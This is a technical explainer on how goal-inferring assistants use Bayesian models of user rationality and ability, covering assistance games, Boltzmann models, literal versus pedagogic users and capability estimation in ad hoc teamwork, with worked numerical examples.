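# Serving users of very different skill with one goal-inferring assistant

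## What a goal-inferring assistant does and how its users differ

A goal-inferring assistant is a machine or program that infers a person's goal from what they do or say, then helps them achieve it. Engineers have built such assistants into wheelchairs and robotic arms, which the user and the assistant control together (an arrangement called shared autonomy). Researchers have proposed the same design for programming tools and chat assistants. One assistant may have to serve specialists, people trying a task for the first time, and people who can operate only a single switch, and it usually starts with no information about which kind of user it is helping.

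An expert and a beginner might have the same sales spreadsheet and both want a table of monthly totals. The expert uses a pivot table, a built-in tool that sums rows by category. The beginner sorts the rows by date and gets ready to add up each month by hand, but the assistant sees only the sort. An expert who sorted by date would probably want a list in date order, since she knows a faster way to get totals, while a beginner might want either the list or the totals. The assistant therefore needs some estimate of the user's skill to infer the goal from the sort.

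### The assistance game

The usual formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows at the start. In the version from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the world is in some state s at each step, the human takes an action h and the assistant takes an action a. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ), where θ is the hidden goal, meaning whatever information determines what the human wants. In the spreadsheet case, θ is either "monthly totals" or "list in date order". For a programming assistant, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

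The human's policy, π(h | s, θ), gives the probability of each human action h in state s when the goal is θ. The assistant's policy cannot take θ as an input, so it depends on the history of states and actions. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

In place of θ the assistant has a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the current state and this belief are enough to act on: some optimal pair of policies ignores everything else about the past. A simple way to choose is to take the action a that maximises

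Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ), summed over all goals θ,

where Q is the value of an action, the reward it brings now plus what it can be expected to bring later. Many systems compute Q as if the goal will become known at the next step. That keeps the calculation manageable, but it gives no credit to actions whose benefit is information, such as asking a question.

Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she should make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that has only seen people make their favourite item will then conclude that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead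 makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot set up to treat an even split as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50, which more than makes up for the loss.

### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model

The belief changes by Bayes' rule. After the human takes action h in state s, the new belief in each goal is

b′(θ) = P(h | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(h | s, θ′) · b(θ′),

with the sum running over every possible goal θ′. In words, the assistant multiplies its old belief in a goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have done what this person did, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rule needs a model of how people act, and everything about the user's skill comes in there.

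The common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(h | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, h; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, h′; θ)), summed over the available actions h′.

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the modelled user picks the better action. At zero, the user picks at random. As β grows without limit, the user takes only the best action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) specifies that in this limit, the user chooses with equal probability between actions that tie for best.

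Invented numbers for the spreadsheet example can illustrate the effect of β. For a user who wants totals, the pivot table has value 2 and sorting by date has value 1. For a user who wants a list, sorting by date has value 2 and the pivot table has value 0. Suppose the assistant starts out 70% confident that the user wants totals, and then the user sorts by date.

| Assumed user | β | Chance of sorting if the goal is totals | Chance of sorting if the goal is a list | Belief in totals after the sort |
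|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 5% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Beginner | 0.5 | 38% | 73% | 55% |

With the expert's β the assistant all but drops the idea that the user wants totals. With the beginner's it still leans towards totals, so a wrong β can be enough to produce the wrong table. (Some authors write the parameter upside down. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, use β for a "temperature" that is near zero for an expert and large for a novice.)

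Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention two justifications for the Boltzmann model in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: it is the least committal distribution that fits certain constraints from observed behaviour, and it describes an agent that must spend effort to find out which option is best. They also object that it treats mistakes as noise, when people's mistakes follow patterns. If the beginner above has never heard of pivot tables, he will not use one however carefully he works, and a low β represents that only crudely. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead model a user who chooses sensibly given mistaken beliefs about how the system responds. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan part of the way, act, and plan again, so that a dead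 end followed by backtracking still counts as evidence about the goal.

### Four differences that "skill" can hide

At least four separate things can make a user's actions look poor to an assistant, so β does not measure skill alone.

Task skill is how well someone can do the task, or knows its subject, without the assistant. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues define an expert as someone who reliably chooses what serves her own goal. This definition matters because a person with an unusual goal can look incompetent to an observer who assumes a common one.

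AI fluency is how well a user steers an AI system by stating needs, checking output and correcting it. Dakan and Feller (2025), two professors who developed a framework for it with the AI company Anthropic, divide it into delegation (deciding whether, when and how to use AI), description (explaining what is wanted), discernment (judging the output) and diligence (taking responsibility for the result). Making one paperclip and one staple is a small example of description. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) lists 24 fluent behaviours, but an assistant can observe only 11 of them in a conversation. For example, a user who silently checks an answer against her own knowledge leaves the same transcript as one who just believes it.

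Users' physical and sensory abilities affect what input the assistant receives. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes people with severe motor impairments who control robots with two-axis joysticks, head tilts, eye-gaze trackers or switches worked by sipping and puffing air. A wheelchair user may know which doorway she wants and still send the wrong command because her hand slipped. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) therefore separates the intended command from the executed one. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a sudden swerve might be a tremor or a change of mind. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), heavy filtering can override what the user meant, while light filtering leaves her to correct for the noise herself. Ability also changes with the situation.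 Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, in *Ability-Based Design*, define it as what people can do in context, which depends on disabling situations, such as using a touchscreen in thick gloves, as well as on disabilities.

Conventions of language are the habits of wording a person shares with some people and not others, such as dialect, technical vocabulary, how directly to ask and how much to leave unsaid. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), someone puts three plates on a table and then asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. The paper's system treats her words as evidence in the same way as her actions. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a person with a given plan would have said them, and multiplies that in. If her phrasing is rare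 in the text that trained the language model, the estimate may be poor, though people who talk as she does would find the request clear. In the repeated assistance game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the two players start with no common language and have to learn over many rounds how to communicate through their actions.

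A user can be high on one of these and low on another. A statistician may write one-line requests and never correct what comes back, while an office worker may write excellent instructions but be unable to spot a meaningless regression. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate items for domain skill and AI-use skill. A single β merges them, so a surgeon with a tremor and a novice with steady hands might get the same low value, although the surgeon needs steadier control and the novice needs advice.

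### User types and legibility

A user type is the bundle of traits (skill, abilities, habits) that an assistant assigns to a user in order to predict and help them. The idea comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, whose types, as Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, explain, fix both what a player wants and how the player acts. For an assistant it is more useful to keep the goal θ apart from the type, here written τ, since one user brings many goals over a week and roughly the same abilities to each. The assistant then updates a joint belief:

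b′(θ, τ) ∝ P(h | s, θ, τ) · b(θ, τ).

In the spreadsheet example, suppose 80% of users are experts, 20% are beginners, and the assistant starts with no other information about this user. After the user sorts by date, the assistant raises its probability that the user is a beginner from 20% to 27% and lowers its probability that the user wants totals from 70% to 22%. A beginner who wanted totals therefore gets a list, even though the assistant correctly applied Bayes' rule to accurate figures about its users.

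The assistant's inferences also depend on which user types it considers. Types are a standard tool in ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met and cannot train with. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that type-based methods assume every newcomer behaves like one of a known list of types. Such a method still assigns a probability to each type when a user fits none of them.

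A type-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing how to help based on both the situation and the estimated user type. Even when the goal is known, the expert might want a finished pivot table, while the beginner might want one with the steps explained.

Legibility is how much a user's observable behaviour tells the assistant about their goal. Roboticists coined the term for the opposite direction, in which a robot moves so that a person can tell where it is heading; *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the robot show its belief about the user's goal. The measure works either way round. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it as

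Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | behaviour up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where f(t) puts extra weight on early moments. Behaviour scores high if the probability settles on the true goal quickly. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses a worst-case count instead: the largest number of steps someone can take before revealing the goal.

Legibility and skill can come apart. With two cups side by side, the most efficient reach is a straight line that could end at either, while a clumsier curve gives the target away early. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out a case in which even a faultless user hits a ceiling. An assistant is helping to build one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs the next block at the side; the second can take it at the side or on top. A user who wants the first shape puts the block at the side, which a faultless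 user with the second shape in mind would also do half the time. The assistant's belief in the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b) and no further, however large β is. If b was 25% it becomes 40%, and the assistant goes on to build the other shape. (The ceiling holds for an assistant that assumes the user acts as if alone. One that expects the user to teach can do better.)

Some users can do little to make their intentions clear. The limited interfaces available to people with severe motor impairments produce sparse, jagged input, and *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) notes that such input carries less direct information about what the person intends.

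### From reading the goal to unequal help

An assistant that serves a mixed public is first trained on a population of users. It then infers each user's goal, estimates what type of user they are, and chooses how to help. A designer may build each step separately. For instance, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses the belief over goals, the state and nearby obstacles to compute how far the machine should take over. In a system trained as a whole, the steps may not exist separately, and any adjustment to the user is a side effect of training. In both cases, the training population affects whom the assistant learns to help. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, train their assistant with a model of a human player, so it learns to help people who act like the model.

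A user may be served worse for three reasons, each of which affects a different term in the formulas. Few users may resemble them, which lowers the assistant's starting belief in their type and their share of the training data. Their behaviour may say little about their goal, so that P(h | s, θ, τ) is nearly the same for every θ and the assistant's belief about the goal barely changes. Or the task may be harder for them, so that they would get a lower reward even if the assistant knew both θ and τ. A group's low score could come from any of these, whichever measure of disparity is used. Telling the assistant the goal would remove the difficulty of inferring it, and changing the mix of users in training would show how much rarity matters. Someone who steers a robotic arm with a sip-and-puff switch may well face all three problems.

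## How a wrong assumption about skill leads to the wrong goal

### Two goals, two users

Suppose a user wants one of two things, A or B, and the assistant starts with no idea which. Each move she makes is towards either A or B, and a move towards her goal is worth 1 more to her than a move towards the other. Under the Boltzmann model, she moves towards her goal with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is 88% for a skilled user with β = 2 and 62% for a less skilled one with β = 0.5. The assistant watches until it is 85% sure of a goal, then acts on it.

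Someone who wants A is exp(β) times as likely to move towards A as someone who wants B. By Bayes' rule, each move towards A therefore multiplies the odds of A by exp(β), and each move towards B divides them by the same amount. The order of the moves makes no difference. If n is the number of moves towards A minus the number towards B, then

odds of A against B = exp(β × n).

Being 85% sure means odds of about 5.7 to 1. An assistant that assumes β = 2 passes that level after one move, when its odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1 (88%). An assistant that assumes β = 0.5 has odds of only 1.6 to 1 after one move and 4.5 to 1 after three net moves. It needs four net moves to reach 7.4 to 1.

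An assistant that assumes β = 2 for everyone always acts after one move, with 88% confidence in the goal it picks. That goal is wrong for 12% of skilled users and 38% of less skilled ones.

If the assistant knows each user's β, it waits for four net moves towards one goal from the less skilled user. Its 88% belief is then accurate, so it is right 88% of the time for both users, but the less skilled user waits longer. Her net count drifts towards her goal by an average of 0.62 − 0.38, or about 0.245, per move. When the assistant stops waiting, the count is four in the right direction 88% of the time and four in the wrong direction 12% of the time, which averages 3.05. By Wald's identity, the average final count equals the drift per move times the average number of moves, so the average wait is 3.05 / 0.245, or about 12 moves.

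The same calculation works for any value of β the assistant assumes. An assistant that waits for a net count of k picks the wrong goal with probability 1/(1 + exp(βk)), where β is the user's true value.

| β the assistant assumes | Net moves it waits for | Skilled user (true β = 2) | Less skilled user (true β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 move, 12% wrong | 1 move, 38% wrong |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 moves, 2% wrong | 3.8 moves, 27% wrong |
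| 0.5 | 4 | 5.2 moves, 0.03% wrong | 12.4 moves, 12% wrong |

The assistant's error rate triples when it mistakes a less skilled user for a skilled one. When it makes the opposite mistake, the user needs about four extra moves, but the assistant almost never infers the wrong goal.

This all assumes that the assistant can wait for more moves. Under a deadline, less skilled users would get more errors instead of a longer wait. If the assistant had to decide after five moves by picking the goal that most of them favored, it would be right for 99% of skilled users and 72% of less skilled ones, even if it knew both βs exactly.

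### Why a low guess is the safer one

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also found that assuming too much skill did far more harm than assuming too little. In their simulated grid worlds, a machine had to infer how much a person valued squares of different colours from demonstrations, choices between two routes, or the moment when the person stopped the machine's own route. They compared three settings of β: the true value, a default of 1 (which many systems use implicitly by leaving β out of the formula), and a value fitted beforehand to 20 pieces of feedback about goals the machine already knew. The fitted value did about as well as the true one, but the default did much worse when the simulated person was very noisy.

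Three propositions explain this. First, if the person makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to her behaviour under her true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the two-goal example, one wrong move multiplies the odds of the true goal by 0.61 if the assistant assumes β = 0.5, and by 0.14 if it assumes β = 2. Second, a higher assumed β makes the assistant more confident, whether or not it has reason to be. Third, if the person never makes a mistake, a low β supposedly does no harm, because her true goal is a best-fitting explanation of her behaviour under any finite β.

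That last proposition is too strong. Its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which can differ from goal to goal. The block-building case from the previous section is a counterexample, because a block that a faultless user places at the side always counts as evidence for the shape that requires it, even when she wants the other shape. The proposition holds when the goals have matching stakes, as A and B do.

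Assuming low skill also doesn't help an assistant decide what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that a machine learned more from a demonstration when the simulated person was reliable, and more from her choice between two routes when she was unreliable. In one test, the person was very reliable at comparing routes (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrating them (β = 0.1). A machine that assumed β = 1 for both underrated her comparisons and asked for the wrong kind of feedback. An assistant that treats everyone as a beginner would presumably make some of these mistakes with experts.

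The paper also includes a study of seven people, who demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from the demonstrations. It made no real difference to the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway, and it helped most when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a very small sample, and slippery controls resemble a difficult interface more than a lack of knowledge. The method also requires people to pursue a goal already given to the machine, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but harder when someone opens a spreadsheet to do their own work.

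### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A low β helps when mistakes are random. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with consistent biases, with mixed results. Fitting β helped with people who cared too much about immediate rewards and with people who focused on the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overrated their chance of a good outcome. The fitted value for an optimist changed from one goal to another, so a value measured on known goals predicted poorly what value would suit a new one. In most of these cases, the machine performed much worse than it could have with a correct model of the bias.

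Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from perfectly rational choice, including noise, short-sightedness, loss aversion and the illusion of control, and gave the machine the correct model of each. With enough data, every kind except loss aversion had some setting at which the irrational person revealed more about her goal than the rational one did. They had expected the rational person's goal to be the easiest to infer.

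In the paper's driving example, a driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she cares about speed, so the machine learns almost nothing from watching her. A driver who plans only a short way ahead also merges if she is in no hurry, but she goes off the road to overtake the car in front if she cares enough about speed. Watching this second driver removes half of the machine's uncertainty about which of four possible preferences she has.

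They also prove that a Boltzmann user's behaviour can fully reveal her goal even when a faultless person's reveals nothing about it, because how often the Boltzmann user errs depends on how much is at stake for her. The proof assumes the machine has the exact probability of each of her actions, which an assistant could not learn from a handful of moves. In the two-goal example, where a skilled user's moves differ completely from one goal to the other, the assistant always infers a more skilled user's goal faster.

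The benefit depends on having the right model. When the machine assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise instead, its conclusions about a biased person could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. The wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases did. In one grid world, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to plan for. The machine concludes that she values the two almost equally. Some of the harm may come from overconfidence, since Chan and colleagues set the assumed β at 10, and a fitted value might have done better.

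Similarly, if the beginner with the spreadsheet has never heard of pivot tables, he will sort by date whichever result he wants, so the sort is no evidence of his goal. The assistant's belief that he wants totals should have stayed at 70%, but it fell to 10% with the expert's β and to 55% with the beginner's. A low β reduces the error but doesn't correct its cause, which is the assistant's assumption that he knows about pivot tables.

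A rough idea of why a person makes mistakes is often enough to improve an assistant's guess about their goal. Chan and colleagues found that a machine given the kind of bias a person had, but not its strength, in many cases did much better than one that treated the person's mistakes as random noise. So did a machine that modeled one form of short-sightedness when the person had another. These results come from simulations, mostly in very small worlds, and real people have several biases at once.

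### Training an assistant with the wrong simulated user

Designers who train an assistant with a simulated user build an assumption about the user's skill into the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users for an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house.

Two of the simulated users learned to build by trial and error, using the training methods PPO and AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with planning ahead. For the imitating and planning users, the table shows the versions trained on all the recordings. A lower prediction error is better.

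| Builder, working alone | Error in predicting real players | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trial and error (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight simulated users and tested it with all the others. The two users that learned by trial and error were far more skilled than real people, and those that only imitated people were too slow. The assistants trained with the two trial-and-error users did worst, and those trained with users that both imitated and planned did best overall.

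This result fits the two-goal example, in which an assistant that expects an expert does badly with everyone else. But it is weak evidence about the effect of skill, because the trial-and-error users differ from people in style as well as speed. Six of the eight simulated users also came from the same 18 recordings, so the comparison favoured assistants trained on users from that group.

The test with real people avoids the second problem. Sixteen participants each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the assistant trained on the planning imitator, with an assistant trained to copy a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant trained on the planning imitator than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human.

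Averages like these don't show whether newcomers gained as much as experienced players. Only five people made the recordings that trained the simulated users, and four of them had played Minecraft before. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a simulated user with a memory of earlier moves can represent a mixture of skill levels within a single model, but with only one newcomer in the recordings, the model had little data on how newcomers play.

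### Reading signals that nobody sent

An assistant can also overestimate how much a user is trying to communicate. In the previous section's example, the human made one paperclip and one staple partly to inform the robot. Another person might make one of each because she felt like it.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she acts so as to teach it. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether people may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed, and the two routes are equally good. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass. Starting from even odds, a robot that sees someone take the pavement and assumes she is literal becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain, because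 a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If she was in fact literal, that certainty is unjustified.

The opposite mistake, reading a teacher literally, is never worse. Milli and Dragan prove this for any game in which both players share a payoff. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff, L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P).

With a pedagogic human, who teaches the robot, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one because it is by definition the best response to that human. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal human, who doesn't teach. With a literal human, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one because it is the best response to that human. So a literal robot with a pedagogic human, U(P, L), does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal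 human, U(L, P).

They then tested the robots on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. These people crossed a grid on which tiles of three colours might each be safe or dangerous, and some of them knew a learner would be watching. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one.

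Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation where every teacher mixed the two styles equally, which best fit the group as a whole, the pedagogic robot identified the right rewards 97% of the time. When the simulated teachers varied as much as the real ones, its accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. So a model that fits the average user can still be wrong about individual users.

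The rest of the shortfall remains unexplained, and better prediction won't necessarily fix it. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that predicts people's actions better is worse at inferring their goals, because its extra accuracy is in details that don't help distinguish between goals. Similarly, in the Minecraft results, pure imitation predicted real players slightly better than imitation plus planning but produced worse assistants.

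Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic reading. Their assistant models a user who acts alone, then an assistant that takes her actions literally, then a user who chooses her actions with that literal assistant in mind. It interprets the real person's actions as those of this last user. In their block-building task, the user places one of the last two blocks and the assistant places the other. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one on top. Because of the ceiling described in the previous section, a literal assistant that starts out less than one-third confident in the wide shape always builds the tall one. The pedagogic assistant takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall", so the user can get either shape without giving anything up. In their view, this gives her more control over the outcome even if the assistant's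 model of her is inaccurate.

The pedagogic assistant treats a block placed at the side as a signal that the user wants the wide shape, which is reliable only if she knows this code. Suppose a quarter of users want the wide shape and the rest want the tall one. The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong for 25% of users. The pedagogic assistant is never wrong for users who signal. But half of the non-signallers who want the tall shape happen to place their block at the side and get the wide one, so the assistant is wrong for 37.5% of non-signallers. Its overall error rate is lower than the literal assistant's only if more than a third of users signal.

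The literal assistant fails everyone who wants the less common shape, while the pedagogic one fails people who don't know that it interprets their moves as a message. Those may often be people with little AI fluency. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, and its certainty depends on the user being highly reliable. A user with a low β would give a much weaker signal.

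### Can behaviour alone separate goal from competence?

An assistant has to make assumptions about how people err because it can't learn this from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

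In the two-goal example, a user who makes 62% of her moves towards A might want A and have β = 0.5. She could also want B and have β = −0.5, which means she moves away from her goal more often than not. Both explanations predict the same moves, so observing more of them can't show which is right.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and merely behaves this way. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is longer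 than the absurd ones because it has to record facts such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways people when they price wine or chocolate.

An assistant has to act on the user's goal, and here the two explanations call for opposite kinds of help, even though they make the same predictions. A similar ambiguity exists in physics, where what we observe is divided into laws and starting conditions, and one could put everything into the starting conditions. That ambiguity does little harm in physics because two explanations that make the same predictions are equally useful to someone who only wants predictions.

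Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, would let an observer infer the rest from data. For the two-goal user, it is enough to assume that β is positive, which means that she does better than chance at getting what she wants. The assistant can then infer both her goal and her skill from a long record of her moves. Her goal is the one most of the moves point to, and her skill is β = ln(f/(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of moves towards that goal. An assistant that assumed the wrong positive β would still find the right goal eventually, because β affects how quickly the odds grow and not their direction. A wrong β does harm in this example only because the assistant acts before it has seen enough moves.

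The same assumption doesn't help with a beginner who has never heard of pivot tables. If he wants totals every month, he sorts by date every month. Each time, an assistant that assumes he is an expert multiplies the odds against totals by about 21, so it becomes more certain of the wrong goal the longer it watches. For this user, the assistant also needs an assumption about which options he knows. The amount of error a method can tolerate therefore depends on the kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before conclusions about the reward go wrong.

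Language model training already uses normative assumptions. Developers commonly train a chat model on people's choices between pairs of answers, with the same β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. A language model estimates the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the less the choice counts. Someone who avoids a common fallacy keeps her full influence, even on a question that most people get wrong. Models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often, even when three-quarters of the training choices were biased.

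That experiment used simulated biased choices and questions with answers that the researchers could treat as correct. Many requests to an assistant have no such answer, and a judge that mistook an unusual preference for an error would reduce the influence of the people who hold it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person over time, so an assumption that seems modest to a designer may suit some users better than others.

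Knowing the overall mix of users helps only partly. Suppose the assistant in the two-goal example knows that half its users have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5, but can't tell which kind it is facing. After one move it is 75% sure of the goal, so it waits. After two moves in the same direction it is 88% sure, and it acts. Across all users whose first two moves agree, the assistant is right 88% of the time, but it is right 98% of the time for the skilled users among them and 73% of the time for the less skilled ones.

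## Estimating a user's abilities from what they do

A rationality parameter describes how often a user errs, but not which tasks are beyond the user's ability. The spreadsheet beginner might do everything well except build pivot tables. To help him, an assistant needs something closer to a list of what he can do. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork have developed ways to estimate such abilities from behaviour.

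### Choosing from a library of types

Albrecht and colleagues describe the general method, in which the designer gives the agent a library of types. Each type is a complete policy, a program that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the partner might take next. Experts can write the types by hand, or software can extract them from records of past partners. The agent starts with a prior probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, averaged over the types.

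Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a room, and at each turn the person picks up either a heavy box or something light. The robot's library has two types of person, an "able" one who picks up a heavy box half the time and an "unable" one who never does. The robot starts out 90% sure that the person is able. Leaving the boxes to her is worth 10 if she can lift them and nothing if she can't. If the robot carries them itself, it neglects other work, so the result is worth 6 whether or not she can lift them.

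| Turns in which she took something light | Belief that she is able | Value of leaving her the boxes | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.0 | Leave them |
| 1 | 82% | 8.2 | Leave them |
| 2 | 69% | 6.9 | Leave them |
| 3 | 53% | 5.3 | Carry them |

(This is a short-sighted calculation. Albrecht and colleagues' agent plans several moves ahead, so it also counts what it would learn by leaving the boxes for another turn.)

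The agent's predictions provably become accurate eventually if the partner's true type is in the agent's library, has a prior above zero and never changes. In simulations of 78 simple two-player games, with ten types in the library including the true one, the agent often identified its partner within three to five rounds. The prior still affected the agent's payoffs long afterwards, because different priors led to different opening moves, the other player adapted to those moves, and the two could settle into a worse pattern than necessary.

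### When the partner is not in the library

Now suppose the person can lift the boxes but always leaves heavy things until last, so neither type describes her. After she chooses light objects for ten turns, the robot assigns a 99% probability to her being unable to lift a box. Albrecht and colleagues warn that such beliefs show only how well each type in the library fits relative to the others and are "no measure of truth".

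The robot may never find out that she can lift a box, because it now carries every box itself and she never gets the chance to lift one. Albrecht and colleagues construct a simple example of this problem. An agent has to choose the same action as a partner who alternates between left and right, but the only partner type in the agent's library alternates in the opposite order. The agent therefore picks the wrong side every time, while always expecting to succeed.

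One remedy they propose is a statistical test. The agent samples the actions a type would have produced in the same situations, scores how well these and the partner's real actions fit the type, and rejects the type if the real score is too unusual compared with the sampled ones. It can then try other types or fall back on a strategy that limits the worst outcome. The test catches types that predict badly, so it wouldn't help with the boxes, where the "unable" type has predicted all her moves correctly.

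Many systems use the closest match. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) guarantees that, with partners unlike any in training, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy it knows. How useful this guarantee is depends on how similar that strategy is. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let the agent decline instead. Their algorithm picks the most likely type from past records and uses it to help estimate whether each candidate policy would respect limits such as avoiding collisions. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "no solution". A wrong type makes these estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as the teammates keep behaving as they did in the records.

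### Inferring a list of abilities

A library of complete policies is tied to one task, but an estimate of a partner's abilities carries over to the next. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) represent these abilities as a vector of ones and zeros, with one entry for each ability. In their simulated household, the vector has 20 entries, which record whether the partner can go to each of five rooms, and pick up, put down or wash things there. An action has no effect if the partner lacks an ability it requires. The robot and its partner both know the goal and the cost of each action, but the robot doesn't know the partner's abilities.

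Bayes' rule would require the probability of everything the pair did, given each possible vector, which is too hard to compute. The method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), replaces that calculation with simulation:

1. The pair finish a task, and the robot records the sequence of states they went through.
2. The robot draws 500 candidate vectors at random. In the household, each ability has an 80% chance of being present in a candidate.
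3. For each candidate, a planner works out a joint plan for the robot and a partner with exactly those abilities.
4. The robot compares each plan with the record and keeps the candidates whose plans come close enough.
5. For each ability, the robot takes all the candidates it has kept, from this task and earlier ones, and works out what fraction have that ability. If the fraction is above one half, it treats the ability as present.
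6. The robot plans the next task using this estimate, carries out only its own part of the plan, and starts again.

For example, if only 12 of the 40 candidates the robot had kept could put things down in the bedroom, it would plan as if its partner couldn't do so. An ability that no task has tested keeps roughly its starting probability, so in the household the robot assumes its partner has it.

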